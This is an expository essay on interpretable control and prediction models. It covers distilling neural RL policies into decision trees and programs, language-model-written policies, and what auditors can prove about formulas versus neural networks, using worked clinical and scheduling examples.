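A control policy is a rule that chooses an action from what a controller observes, such as how hard to brake given the distance to the car ahead. The controller applies the rule repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Each step produces a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, which is the total reward over a run.

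Developers can search directly for a symbolic policy, scoring each candidate program by its return. They can also distill a trained network by fitting a tree, formula or program that imitates it. The copy's fidelity is the share of decisions on which it agrees with the network.

### Copying a network step by step

Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, distilled a network that decides which job a supercomputer runs next. The network scores up to 20 waiting jobs, using each job's size, its expected running time and how busy the system is. The job with the highest score starts. The distillation goes like this:

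1. Run the network on a record of 10,000 past jobs, and save each situation with the network's score.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the scores.
3. Let the tree do the scheduling on the same record, and save the situations that arise.
4. Have the network score those new situations too.
5. Add them to the data, fit a new tree and return to step 3. Li and colleagues set a limit of five rounds.

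Steps 3 to 5 come from an earlier algorithm called DAgger. Li and colleagues needed them because a tree fitted only once behaved unpredictably. Its scores differ slightly from the network's, so it eventually starts a different job than the network would. The queue then no longer resembles any in the network's record, and the tree was fitted without examples of what to do next.

The tree also grew too large, so they trained it only on moments when the queue was longer than a set threshold, since the choice hardly matters with one or two jobs waiting. They report that the resulting tree scheduled about as well as the network.

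### How 99% agreement can fail

If a copy agrees with its network on 99% of steps and the disagreements are independent, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of 200-step runs have no disagreements. The share of runs that fail depends on how often a disagreement is fatal.

| Disagreements that end the run | Runs that fail within 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% |
| All | 87% |

In the last case, the copy completes an average of 86 steps. To finish 99% of its runs, it would have to agree with the network on 99.995% of steps. These figures are optimistic because they assume a constant rate of disagreement. After one mistake, a real copy is more likely to be in an unfamiliar situation and make another.

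*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an artificial example in which a copy that agrees with the expert policy more often earns less reward. With one choice of settings, the expert walks left along a row of positions and steps down just before the end to collect a reward of 300. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert on 99 of its 100 moves but earns nothing because it never steps down. A copy that always goes right agrees on only one move and earns more than 299 at the other end.

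Their method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be expensive. The weight of a situation s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects if it keeps control, and Q(s, a) is the return if it first takes action a. The minimum is over all the available actions. Take cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must move to keep a pole upright. If the pole is nearly vertical, a push either way costs almost nothing, so the weight is close to zero. If the pole is about to fall and 150 steps remain, the wrong push loses nearly all of them, so the weight is close to 150.

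On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without these weights needed 7,967. The table shows VIPER's trees next to the networks they imitate.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

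The half-cheetah tree kept 96% of the network's return, but nobody could read a tree that large. VIPER may make its trees larger than necessary, however. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### Copies written as programs

A program can be a more natural way to copy a network than a tree. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL; Verma and colleagues, 2018) trains a network and then uses it to guide a local search through programs in a restricted language. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that PIRL's programs for a car-racing game switch between several PID controllers. A PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, sets its output from the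 current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

PROPEL, a 2019 successor, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to improve a policy in a larger, more flexible space than that of programs, finds the program that best imitates the result, and starts the next round from that program.

Both approaches depend on whether the language can express what the network does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the distilled policy performs poorly when a tree can't approximate the expert well. Bastani and colleagues noted that PIRL's programs did worse than networks even on cart-pole. The same limit applies to programs learned without copying a network. *DiPRL* (2026) learns programs in a language whose only control structure is if-else, and warns that it may settle on a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs a loop.

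### What an auditor can certify

VIPER's tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to look for a situation in which the tree would lose. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

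The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. So neither the fault in the tree nor the proof about the repaired tree is evidence for or against the network.

The same is true of any copy whose fidelity is below 100%. At 99.9% fidelity, a controller that makes ten decisions a second differs from its copy about 36 times an hour, and each time it might break a rule that the copy always obeys. Even full agreement in testing would not rule out differences in situations that the tests didn't cover.

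An auditor can therefore certify the distilled model only if it is the one deployed. If a developer deploys the network and submits the tree as documentation, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, with the unfaithfulness that Rudin criticised. The tree's fidelity to the network hardly matters if the tree runs the machine, because the auditor can then judge it by its own return and by what has been proved about it.

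A copy meant for deployment may perform better if it is less faithful to the original network. In *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) distilled Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, into decision trees that compare two or three tasks at a time. The trees use ten features familiar from hand-written schedulers, such as how much work remains in a job. The researchers then replaced Decima's method of sharing out processors with an equal split, and retrained the trees on cases where a simple rule had done better than the network. They report shorter completion times than Decima's, but a developer rewarded only for fidelity would have had to keep Decima's mistakes.

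### Reading a program out of the weights

Distillation treats the network as a black box and copies its behaviour. Another approach is to look inside the network for the algorithm it has learned. MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, did this automatically for small recurrent networks. The LSTM in the intensive-care tests is also a recurrent network.

For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit has to store only the carry, so its memory should cluster around two values. MIPS labels such clusters with whole numbers and tabulates how each input changes the number. The table for this network has eight rows, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. Symbolic regression then finds formulas that reproduce the table. The new digit is the remainder when the sum of the two digits and the carry is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 if that sum is at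 least 2.

MIPS recovered working Python code for 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs.

The method requires a memory with a small number of distinct states, which larger networks rarely have. As of 2026, nobody appears to have turned a complete image or language network into readable code. Researchers have had more success with parts of networks. Malafaia and colleagues replaced the final stage of their skin-lesion model with formulas, and GPT-6 Astra located and repaired the fault in how TabPFN handled signs. In both cases, most of the computation stayed in a network. An auditor who wants a program for the whole task will usually do better with one found by direct search.

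### AlphaEvolve's formula for Google's data centres

Direct search has already put one formula into use on a very large scale. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, and other jobs then can't use those processors. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system mentioned earlier, evolved a scoring rule to reduce this waste. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

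−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 processors, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine scores badly because the job would use half its processors but hardly any of its memory. The terms m/c and c/m penalise this imbalance, while c and m favour machines with plenty of spare capacity. A reader can also see that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero, and ask how the surrounding code prevents it.

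Borg applies the formula only to machines it has already found can run the job, so a poor score can waste capacity but can't put a job on a machine where it doesn't fit.

AlphaEvolve tested its candidates in a simulator that used past workloads. Engineers checked the formula on newer workloads before introducing it everywhere. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the formula had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The team chose the formula over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

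This account comes from Google alone, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on its private workloads. The setting also suited the method unusually well, because replaying old workloads takes few resources and a bad candidate in a simulator harms nobody. Hospitals have no comparable simulator for their patients.

### Policies written by language models

Three studies from 2026 compared neural policies with programs that language models wrote or helped to write. *Code to Control*, by Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, used six Atari games. Gumin and colleagues built 14 games with continuous movement, including chases, mazes and football. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, by Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, used 13 simulated fluid-flow problems, such as reducing drag. The table compares the best programs with the trained networks.

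| Tasks | Program better | Equal | Network better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Atari games | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 14 continuous games | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 flow problems | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The networks in the first two rows were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. For each flow problem, Garnier and colleagues used the best of PPO and two other algorithms.

In the Atari study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python policy, received a record of the resulting game, and revised the policy up to 19 times. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The record showed that the paddle kept arriving late, so Haiku changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later and to respond to smaller gaps. The revised program finished the next game 18 points ahead. It had taken 25,312 steps of play to reach that score, and PPO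 needed far more, up to 20 million, to overtake it. However, Ahmed and colleagues report the best game in each run, and 72% of games scored below the best so far, so a developer has to keep the best version rather than the latest.

The flow study gave both sides the same number of simulation steps. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40% and the best network by about 30%. One printed policy controls jets that smooth the waves on a thin film of liquid. From the flow upstream of each jet, it computes

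σ = μ − 0.58s + 0.92κ − 0.23ℓ

where μ is the average deviation from the normal flow, s is the difference between the two ends of the measured stretch, κ is how far the middle bulges above the ends, and ℓ is the deviation at the last point. For jet number j, the policy then sets

target = −0.35 × 0.95ʲ × (σ from 11 steps earlier) + 0.03

command = 0.16 × target + 0.84 × previous command

It limits the target to between −1 and 1 and ignores very small values. An engineer can see that the policy uses an old value of σ because a wave takes time to travel from the sensors to the jet. The second line also guarantees that no command changes by more than 0.32 in one step. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the coding agent kept this structure and changed only a few constants, such as the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8.

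Results depended heavily on the language model. On seven of the flow problems, scored so that the best network's improvement is roughly 1, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 1.13 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.50. Codex cost about $12 per problem.

Gumin and colleagues used a small language designed for game characters, with operations such as measuring the free distance in a given direction. They compared an exhaustive search of short programs, a coding agent, and a combination in which the agent wrote an outline with a gap and the search tried every short expression that could fill it. Each method had 20 minutes per game. Relative to 1.00 for the search alone, the agent alone averaged 0.76 and the combination 1.23. The search tested about two million programs per game on a laptop, while the agent alone tested about 540.

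The ten wins over PPO in this study call for some caution. Gumin and colleagues score a policy by its worst result over several random levels. They used that score to search for programs, whereas PPO maximises the average. In a game of avoiding cats, PPO averaged 3,031, but its worst result was 595, compared with 1,572 for the program. The search also appears to have selected programs on the same levels used for the final scores. An overseer may well care most about the worst case, but a fair test would optimise both the programs and PPO for it and score them on new levels.

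Programs can overfit as networks do. In Hu, Tong and colleagues' *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), GPT-4o-mini evolved programs to land a simulated spacecraft, using images of earlier attempts to identify faults. A score above 1.00 means that every landing succeeded. On the five training cases, the programs averaged 1.09 and networks trained with PPO averaged 1.03. On ten test cases, the programs fell to 0.82 and the networks to 0.85. On a car-racing task, the programs scored slightly lower than the networks in training (98.1 against 99.2) and slightly higher in testing (96.4 against 94.5).

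### Tasks where programs lose

Some programs score lower than neural controllers because of the language they are written in. In one of Gumin and colleagues' games, a character scores by pressing a button while avoiding cats. PPO scored 157 and the best program scored 24. Both circled the button, but the language did not let a program press it as rapidly. A developer could fix this by changing the language, though an overseer may have wanted the restriction.

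Other tasks need memory or planning. The best maze program uses only free distances and the direction of the goal as inputs. It beat PPO, but it can get stuck in a wide dead end, where every promising direction leads back to the wall.

Robots with many joints are harder still. For these, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a list of features, such as body posture and a rhythmic timing signal, and used random search to fit the weights that turn the features into forces at the joints. The half-cheetah scored 3,959 and ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid scored 473 but ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point. Most of its score came from a reward for staying upright, so someone who saw only the score could think it had walked. Hopper and Walker2d, two other simulated robots, also scored over 1,000 each while moving less than four metres.

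In Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), a program scored 11,837 on half-cheetah, which Weng places in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. The program combines readable gait rules with planning. At each step, it simulates short stretches of the future with a physics model and picks the most promising action. On Ant, a four-legged robot, rules alone scored 3,162, and planning raised the average to about 6,000. Planning makes the policy harder to audit, because its actions depend on the simulations as well as the rules.

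Weng also ran a coding agent on 57 Atari games without human help. After about ten million steps, the median program that worked from the screen image scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is human level, and two versions of PPO scored 0.88 and 0.92. PPO was far ahead on several games, including Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. PPO is also a modest baseline, since later neural methods score much higher on Atari.

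The clearest failure was on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of precise moves and gives few rewards. One run reached 400 points, but its program essentially replayed a memorised route of 86 moves, almost regardless of what was on the screen.

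## What can be proved about a formula or program

Bastani and colleagues proved that a small decision tree never loses at Pong, an example of what an auditor can establish without test data. An auditor can also reproduce a model's decisions exactly, prove limits on its output, prove that the output always moves in the expected direction when an input changes, and find the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision. The table shows how well each check works for three groups of models.

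| Guarantee | Short formula or loop-free program | Decision tree or weighted sum | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | By hand | By hand | With the same weights, software and hardware |
| Limits on the output | Yes, sometimes loose | Exact | Yes, often very loose |
| Output moves in one direction | Usually, from the derivative | From the weights or end points | Easy only if designed in |
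| Smallest change that flips a decision | Usually, as there are few inputs | Fast | Can take far too long |
| Other properties, checked by a solver | Usually | Yes | Mostly for small regions of inputs |

### Reproducing a decision

Suppose a patient has had several visits while on three blood-pressure drugs, a mean systolic pressure of 135, 50 mentions of hypertension in the notes and a variation in visits of 0.5, but meets no other condition in FEAT's hypertension formula. The score is

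−3.96 + 1.33 + 0.95 + 0.42 − 0.52 × 0.5 = −1.52

which is a probability of 0.18. Anyone who has the formula and the patient's numbers can confirm this years later without the original software.

The auditor needs the numbers the model received, though. La Cava and colleagues replaced missing values with the median, so to check the result for a patient who never had a calcium test, the auditor has to know the median calcium reading in the study's data. Rounding can matter too. The 2023 paper gives the blood-pressure cut-off as 128.6, while the code that Aldeia and colleagues printed uses 128.64. A patient with a mean of 128.62 gains 0.95 points under one version and nothing under the other. The two versions' calcium cut-offs, above 10.1 and at least 10.15, give the same result for any laboratory that reports one decimal place.

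Reproducing a neural network's output takes more care. Computers round after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large network performs millions of additions, and different hardware may order them differently.

The organisers of an annual contest for software that proves properties of neural networks had to deal with this problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that they fixed the exact version of the software that ran the networks and put results that missed a limit by at most 0.0001 into a separate category. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation. For a bank or hospital, this affects only people very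 close to a threshold, and archiving the software along with the weights should usually be enough.

### Limits on the output

Interval arithmetic replaces each input with a range and works out the resulting range at every step. For example, the formula for mean arterial pressure is 1/3 × S + 2/3 × D. If S is between 90 and 180 and D is between 60 and 110, the S term is between 30 and 60 and the D term is between 40 and 73.3, so the result is between 70 and 133.3. These limits are exact because each variable appears only once.

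Writing the same function as D + (S − D)/3 gives looser limits. S − D lies between −20 and 120, so a third of it lies between −6.7 and 40. Adding D gives a range from 53.3 to 150. This range is too wide because the calculation treats the two Ds as if they could differ, but it is still safe because the true result can never fall outside it. The auditor can tighten it by splitting the range of D in half and repeating the calculation for each half, which gives overall limits of 61.7 and 141.7. More splits bring the limits closer to the exact ones.

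For a program made of conditions, the auditor adds up the largest and smallest possible contributions. The tuned GPT-4o program for resistant hypertension, which had an AUPRC of 0.85, starts at zero and changes as follows:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| At least two high readings while on three drugs | +0.31 |
| Visits while on four or more drugs, above a cut-off | +0.28 |
| Mean systolic pressure above 140 | +0.12 |
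| Mean diastolic pressure above 80 | +0.07 |
| More than five high readings while on three drugs | +0.02 |
| More than five high readings while on two drugs | −0.16 |

It may then multiply the total by 0.45, by 0.77 or by both. The highest possible output is therefore 0.80 and the lowest is −0.16. A patient who has six high readings while on two drugs and none of the other findings gets a negative probability.

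The program caps its output at 1, which the output can never reach, but has no line to stop it from going below 0. In GPT-4o's own version, all six changes were positive and added up to 1.2, so the cap was useful. The numerical optimiser then changed the constants and made the last one negative. AUPRC depends only on ranking, so it could not reveal the fault.

The same method works for other models, with different precision. In an additive model, the auditor adds the lowest points of all the curves to get the lower limit, and the highest points to get the upper limit. In a random forest, averaging the lowest end point of every tree gives a safe lower limit, but it is often loose because there may be no patient who reaches all those end points. In a neural network, the calculated ranges tend to widen with every layer.

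Small networks are still manageable. The cholesterol network described at the start has only three inputs. If an auditor divides the range of each input into 100 pieces, a computer can easily calculate limits on the output for each of the million combinations. This should locate most of the inputs that lead to a negative LDL. For this kind of guarantee, the size of the model and its number of inputs matter more than whether it is a formula or a network.

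### The hypertension formula as printed

The limits on FEAT's formula show that only a patient who meets all five conditions can exceed the probability threshold of 0.40, which is a serious problem. The conditions add at most 3.59 to the offset of −3.96, so the highest possible score is −0.37, which gives a probability of 0.41. The threshold corresponds to a score of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, only 0.035 below that maximum. The smallest weight is 0.40, so missing any condition puts a patient below the threshold.

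The margin also disappears if the standard deviation of a patient's yearly visits while on two drugs exceeds 0.035/0.52, or about 0.07. Over the 11 years of records, from 2007 to 2017, one extra visit in a single year gives a standard deviation of about 0.29. As printed, the model therefore flags only patients who meet all five conditions and had the same number of these visits every year.

La Cava and colleagues describe quite different patients. Most of the patients their model flagged had several visits while on three drugs. They also had either high systolic pressure and many mentions of hypertension, or several visits a year while on four or more drugs. The table shows the printed formula's output for such patients if their visits did not vary.

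| Conditions met | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.37 | 0.41 |
| All except high calcium | −0.77 | 0.32 |
| Three drugs, systolic pressure, mentions of hypertension | −1.26 | 0.22 |
| Three drugs, four or more drugs | −2.14 | 0.11 |

Aldeia and colleagues are unlikely to have mistyped the offset when they turned the 2023 paper's diagram into code, because an earlier version of the diagram, in the 2020 preprint by La Cava, Lee and colleagues, *Application of concise machine learning*, has the same weights and the same offset of −3.96. The threshold isn't in doubt either, since *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension*, a 2023 post from the research group Cava Lab, also states that an output above 0.4 counts as positive.

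The printed formula and the threshold therefore can't both describe the model that caught 62% of cases. The relative weights are probably right, because the retyped formula ranked the test patients about as well as the original did. If the software had rescaled each input separately, the retyped formula would probably have ranked them differently. The mismatch more likely comes from the offset or the threshold.

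One possible explanation is FEAT's balanced log loss. With 103 training patients who had resistant hypertension and 796 who did not, balancing typically raises the offset by about ln(796/103) = 2.04. If the diagram shows the offset without this adjustment, the adjusted offset would be −1.92. The last two patients in the table would then have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.48, and the model would flag both, as La Cava and colleagues describe. Checking the original code would confirm or rule out this guess.

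A hospital that installed the printed version would flag almost nobody. AUROC and AUPRC would not reveal this fault, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A reader can find it with a few lines of arithmetic, but finding a similar fault in the random forest would require running the forest on patients or searching thousands of nodes.

### Proving that the output moves in the right direction

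A model is monotone in an input if raising the input never lowers the output, or never raises it. A regulator might insist, for example, that more missed payments never improve a credit score. For a smooth formula, the auditor differentiates it and finds the limits of the derivative. The SRBench formula for the length of a planet's year, 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, has the derivative

1.98 × 0.66 × (1 − tanh²(0.66a − 0.56))

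Since tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, the derivative is always positive, so the formula correctly gives a longer year for a more distant planet. It still has the false ceiling described earlier, so monotonicity alone is a modest guarantee.

In a model with cut-offs, the output changes only in jumps, and the auditor checks the direction of each jump. All five conditions in FEAT's formula add to the score, so a higher blood pressure can never lower it. The GPT-4o program fails a similar test, because a sixth high reading in a patient on two drugs lowers the total by 0.16. There may be a good medical reason, since such a patient may need a third drug. But the optimiser made this change negative, so a clinician should decide whether to keep it.

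Developers can also impose monotonicity during the search. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) uses interval arithmetic to bound the values of each candidate formula and its derivatives. One version discards any formula that might break a constraint, while another lets such formulas keep evolving in a separate population. In tests on 19 synthetic and four real problems, both versions found formulas that met the constraints, while ordinary symbolic regression did not. Polynomials fitted under the same constraints were the most accurate on new data but much longer.

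This method may reject a monotone formula because the limits can be too wide, but it should never accept a non-monotone one if the inputs stay within the ranges the developer specified.

Other models can also be guaranteed monotone. Developers can force the curves of an additive model to rise, and a neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and all its activation functions rise. With a short formula, an outsider can check for monotonicity afterwards, even if the developer never considered it.

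### The smallest change that flips a decision

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with five or more risk points. An applicant has four points for a missed payment, three for high card balances, two for a new job and one for a recent move. That makes ten, so she has to lose at least six to avoid refusal. In a weighted sum, each change has the same effect whatever else changes, so the auditor can find the smallest number of changes by starting with the largest. Removing the missed payment and the card balances takes off seven points, and no single change takes off six, so she needs two changes.

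The applicant can't undo a missed payment. If the auditor excludes that item, the applicant has to change all three of the others, which takes off exactly six points. This partly answers Rudin's objection that the easiest change differs from person to person, since the auditor can repeat the calculation using only the items each person can change.

For a decision tree, the auditor looks at each end point that gives the opposite decision, counts the answers that would have to change to reach it, and takes the lowest count. For a neural network, changing one input can alter the effect of another, so this shortcut doesn't work. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion combinations to consider, and with 100, about 10³⁰.

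Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that this difference is fundamental, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. They compared linear models, neural networks and free binary decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches may rejoin), all with yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" in the table means that the time grows only polynomially with the model's size.

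| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

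No known method answers the NP-complete and coNP-complete questions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe the last two classes are even harder. A set of facts settles a decision if nothing else about the person could change it. For example, in the CORELS rule list for predicting reoffending, having more than three prior offences settles the decision by itself.

Every question is at least as hard to answer for networks as for the other models, but neither trees nor linear models are easiest on every question. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard for decision diagrams, and counting is as hard for a linear model as for a network. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones.

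*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends these results to the question of how much an input could change without altering the decision, as in "even if you had earned $10,000 more, the bank would have refused". Answering this is as hard as finding the smallest change that flips the decision, so it is again easier for linear models and decision diagrams than for networks. The smallest change may also produce a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, so *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the questions for realistic inputs only.

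Among formulas, these results cover only trees and weighted sums. A neural network with the usual activation function, max(0, x), is a formula built from sums, products and maximums, so formulas in general are at least as hard to explain as networks. A short formula avoids this difficulty because it has few inputs, so a computer can try every combination of them.

### Checking other properties with a solver

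To prove a property, the auditor gives a solver the model and the opposite of the property, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies both. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input. Any input it does find is an example of the fault.

For FEAT's printed formula, the auditor could use the solver to search for a patient whose mean systolic pressure is below 128.64 and whose probability is above 0.40. No such patient exists, because without the 0.95 points for blood pressure the highest possible score is −1.32, and a probability of 0.40 requires −0.405. For the GPT-4o program, the auditor could search for an output below zero, and the solver would return something like the patient with six high readings while on two drugs.

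Some properties compare two people, such as a fairness rule that two defendants who differ only in sex must get the same prediction. To check such a property, the solver needs two copies of the model. For the CORELS list, it would soon find a man and a woman, both 19 and with no record, who get different predictions.

Until 2026, the neural-network competition's standard format could not express properties of this kind, because a specification could not use the same network more than once. Ladner and colleagues introduced a version that allows this, and most of the competing tools could read most of the problems written in it.

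### How far neural-network verifiers reach

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. Each tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The time limits for each set of problems may total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof is much worse than no proof.

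The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the idea in the blood-pressure example. It calculates limits for the output and splits the problem when those limits are too loose. It tracks the limits as linear functions of the inputs, which loses less information than plain ranges, and runs on graphics processors. It can handle most common kinds of network, including transformers.

The competition's problems ranged from small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions to image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has more than 100 million weights. For image classifiers, the property to prove is usually that the label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most a small amount. Such a proof covers only slight variations of one photograph. It doesn't show that the label was right, and it doesn't apply to another patient's photograph.

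Better software won't remove this limitation, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values are a melanoma. An auditor can write much more useful specifications for the columns of a medical record, such as "systolic pressure above 140", whichever model uses those columns. If the model is a small network, a verifier may be able to prove the same properties for it as for a formula. Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying large networks as an open problem.

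The proofs also have a small gap because many verifiers analyze the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. Earlier competitions allowed for this by loosening the specification slightly, but one tool could then prove a property that another refuted, and in principle both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to meet the original specification before it can overturn another tool's proof.

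### Questions that no general method can answer

An auditor may want to know whether a simplified formula equals the original. Expanding the brackets shows that D + (S − D)/3 equals 1/3 × S + 2/3 × D. But in 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always determine whether two formulas are equal if they can combine ordinary arithmetic and constants such as π with the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

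Sine causes much of the difficulty in proving properties of a formula. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with sines can encode equations in whole numbers, and no general method can decide whether those have a solution. Formulas that use only addition, multiplication and comparisons avoid this problem. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any question about real numbers stated in those terms, although it may be very slow. A developer who expects an audit should leave sine out of the search unless the data are periodic.

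Richardson's result rules out a method that works for every formula, but many individual formulas are easy to check. Auditors also rarely need to prove exact equality. If they only have to show that two formulas differ by less than 0.01 over a limited range of inputs, they can usually do so with interval arithmetic by splitting the range into small enough pieces.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what unrestricted programs compute, such as whether a Python function ever returns a negative number. The difficulty comes from loops that may run forever. A program without loops always stops and has a finite number of paths, so an auditor can check them one at a time. The GPT-4o program has eight conditions, so it has at most 256 paths. A loop with a fixed maximum number of rounds is also acceptable, because a computer can write out each round.

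Checking every path through a program can still take too long. Forty conditions in a row allow about a trillion paths, although a good solver can rule out many at once. A program without loops can also contain sines, which can make its properties hard to prove.

Rice's theorem applies to the unrestricted Python that a language model might write, but not to an ordinary feed-forward network, which has no loops. The theorem is therefore no argument for preferring programs to neural networks. An overseer who wants programs with provable properties has to restrict the language before the search begins.

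### What short length guarantees about accuracy

All the guarantees so far concern what a model computes, and a model can satisfy them and still be wrong about patients. Learning theory does offer a guarantee about accuracy that depends on length. For any one program chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on m random training cases by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). There are at most 2^L programs with a description of L bits. Multiplying the two and setting the result to 5% shows that, with 95% confidence, the true error of every such program exceeds its training error by at most

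√((L ln 2 + ln 20)/(2m))

For 400 bits and 10,000 cases, this is √((277.3 + 3.0)/20,000) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The guarantee holds no matter how the developer searched, because it covers all the programs at once.

A fresh test set gives a much smaller margin. The auditor then has only one program to consider, so the term for length disappears, and 10,000 new cases give √(3.0/20,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 points. (The 1.4-point margin given earlier for the same number of cases is wider because it also limits how far the true error can lie below the measured one.) This method applies to any model, including a neural network with a billion weights. An auditor needs only 107 fresh cases to match the 12-point margin of the 400-bit program.

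The guarantee is stronger if the program makes no mistakes in training. Singhal and colleagues give the limit on the true error in this case as

(L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ))/m

where L is now the number of characters, |Σ| is the number of different characters allowed and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 50 characters of 8 bits each, again 400 bits in all, 10,000 cases give 2.9%. But no mistakes on 10,000 fresh cases would give 0.03%. A perfect fit is also realistic only for tasks like parity, where an exact rule exists.

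The guarantee based on length is useless for FEAT's hypertension formula. Naming six of 331 variables takes about 50 bits and 12 constants at 10 bits each take 120, so the formula needs perhaps 200 bits once its structure is included. With 899 training patients, this gives a margin of 28 percentage points, but a model that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 11% of those patients. The 200 randomly chosen test patients give a margin of 8.7 points, regardless of the formula's length.

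Short length therefore gives an auditor no special assurance of accuracy if new labelled cases are available. Both guarantees also assume that future patients come from the same population as those in the data. If a hospital changes its drugs or laboratory methods, neither guarantee covers the new patients, but the limits and directions proved from the formula's text remain true.

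## What people can and cannot learn by reading the model

A solver can check a property only after someone has thought of it, and people usually think of properties by reading the model. Two models from the tests on medical records show how much a careful reader can find and which questions can't be answered without data.

### A rule whose sign changed

Tuning made one weight in GPT-4o's program for resistant hypertension negative. Aldeia and colleagues printed the original constants next to the tuned ones, so readers can see that the weight for having more than five high readings while on two drugs went from 0.1 to -0.16.

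Either sign is plausible. Many high readings despite two drugs suggest stubborn blood pressure, which would make resistant hypertension more likely. They also suggest the doctor kept the patient on two drugs for a long time, which would make it less likely, because the definition requires at least three. The optimiser may also have fitted a chance pattern in the 103 training cases. A reader can spot the change in seconds but can't tell which explanation is right. To find out, an auditor would compare new patients who have many high readings on two drugs with new patients who don't but are alike on the other rules.

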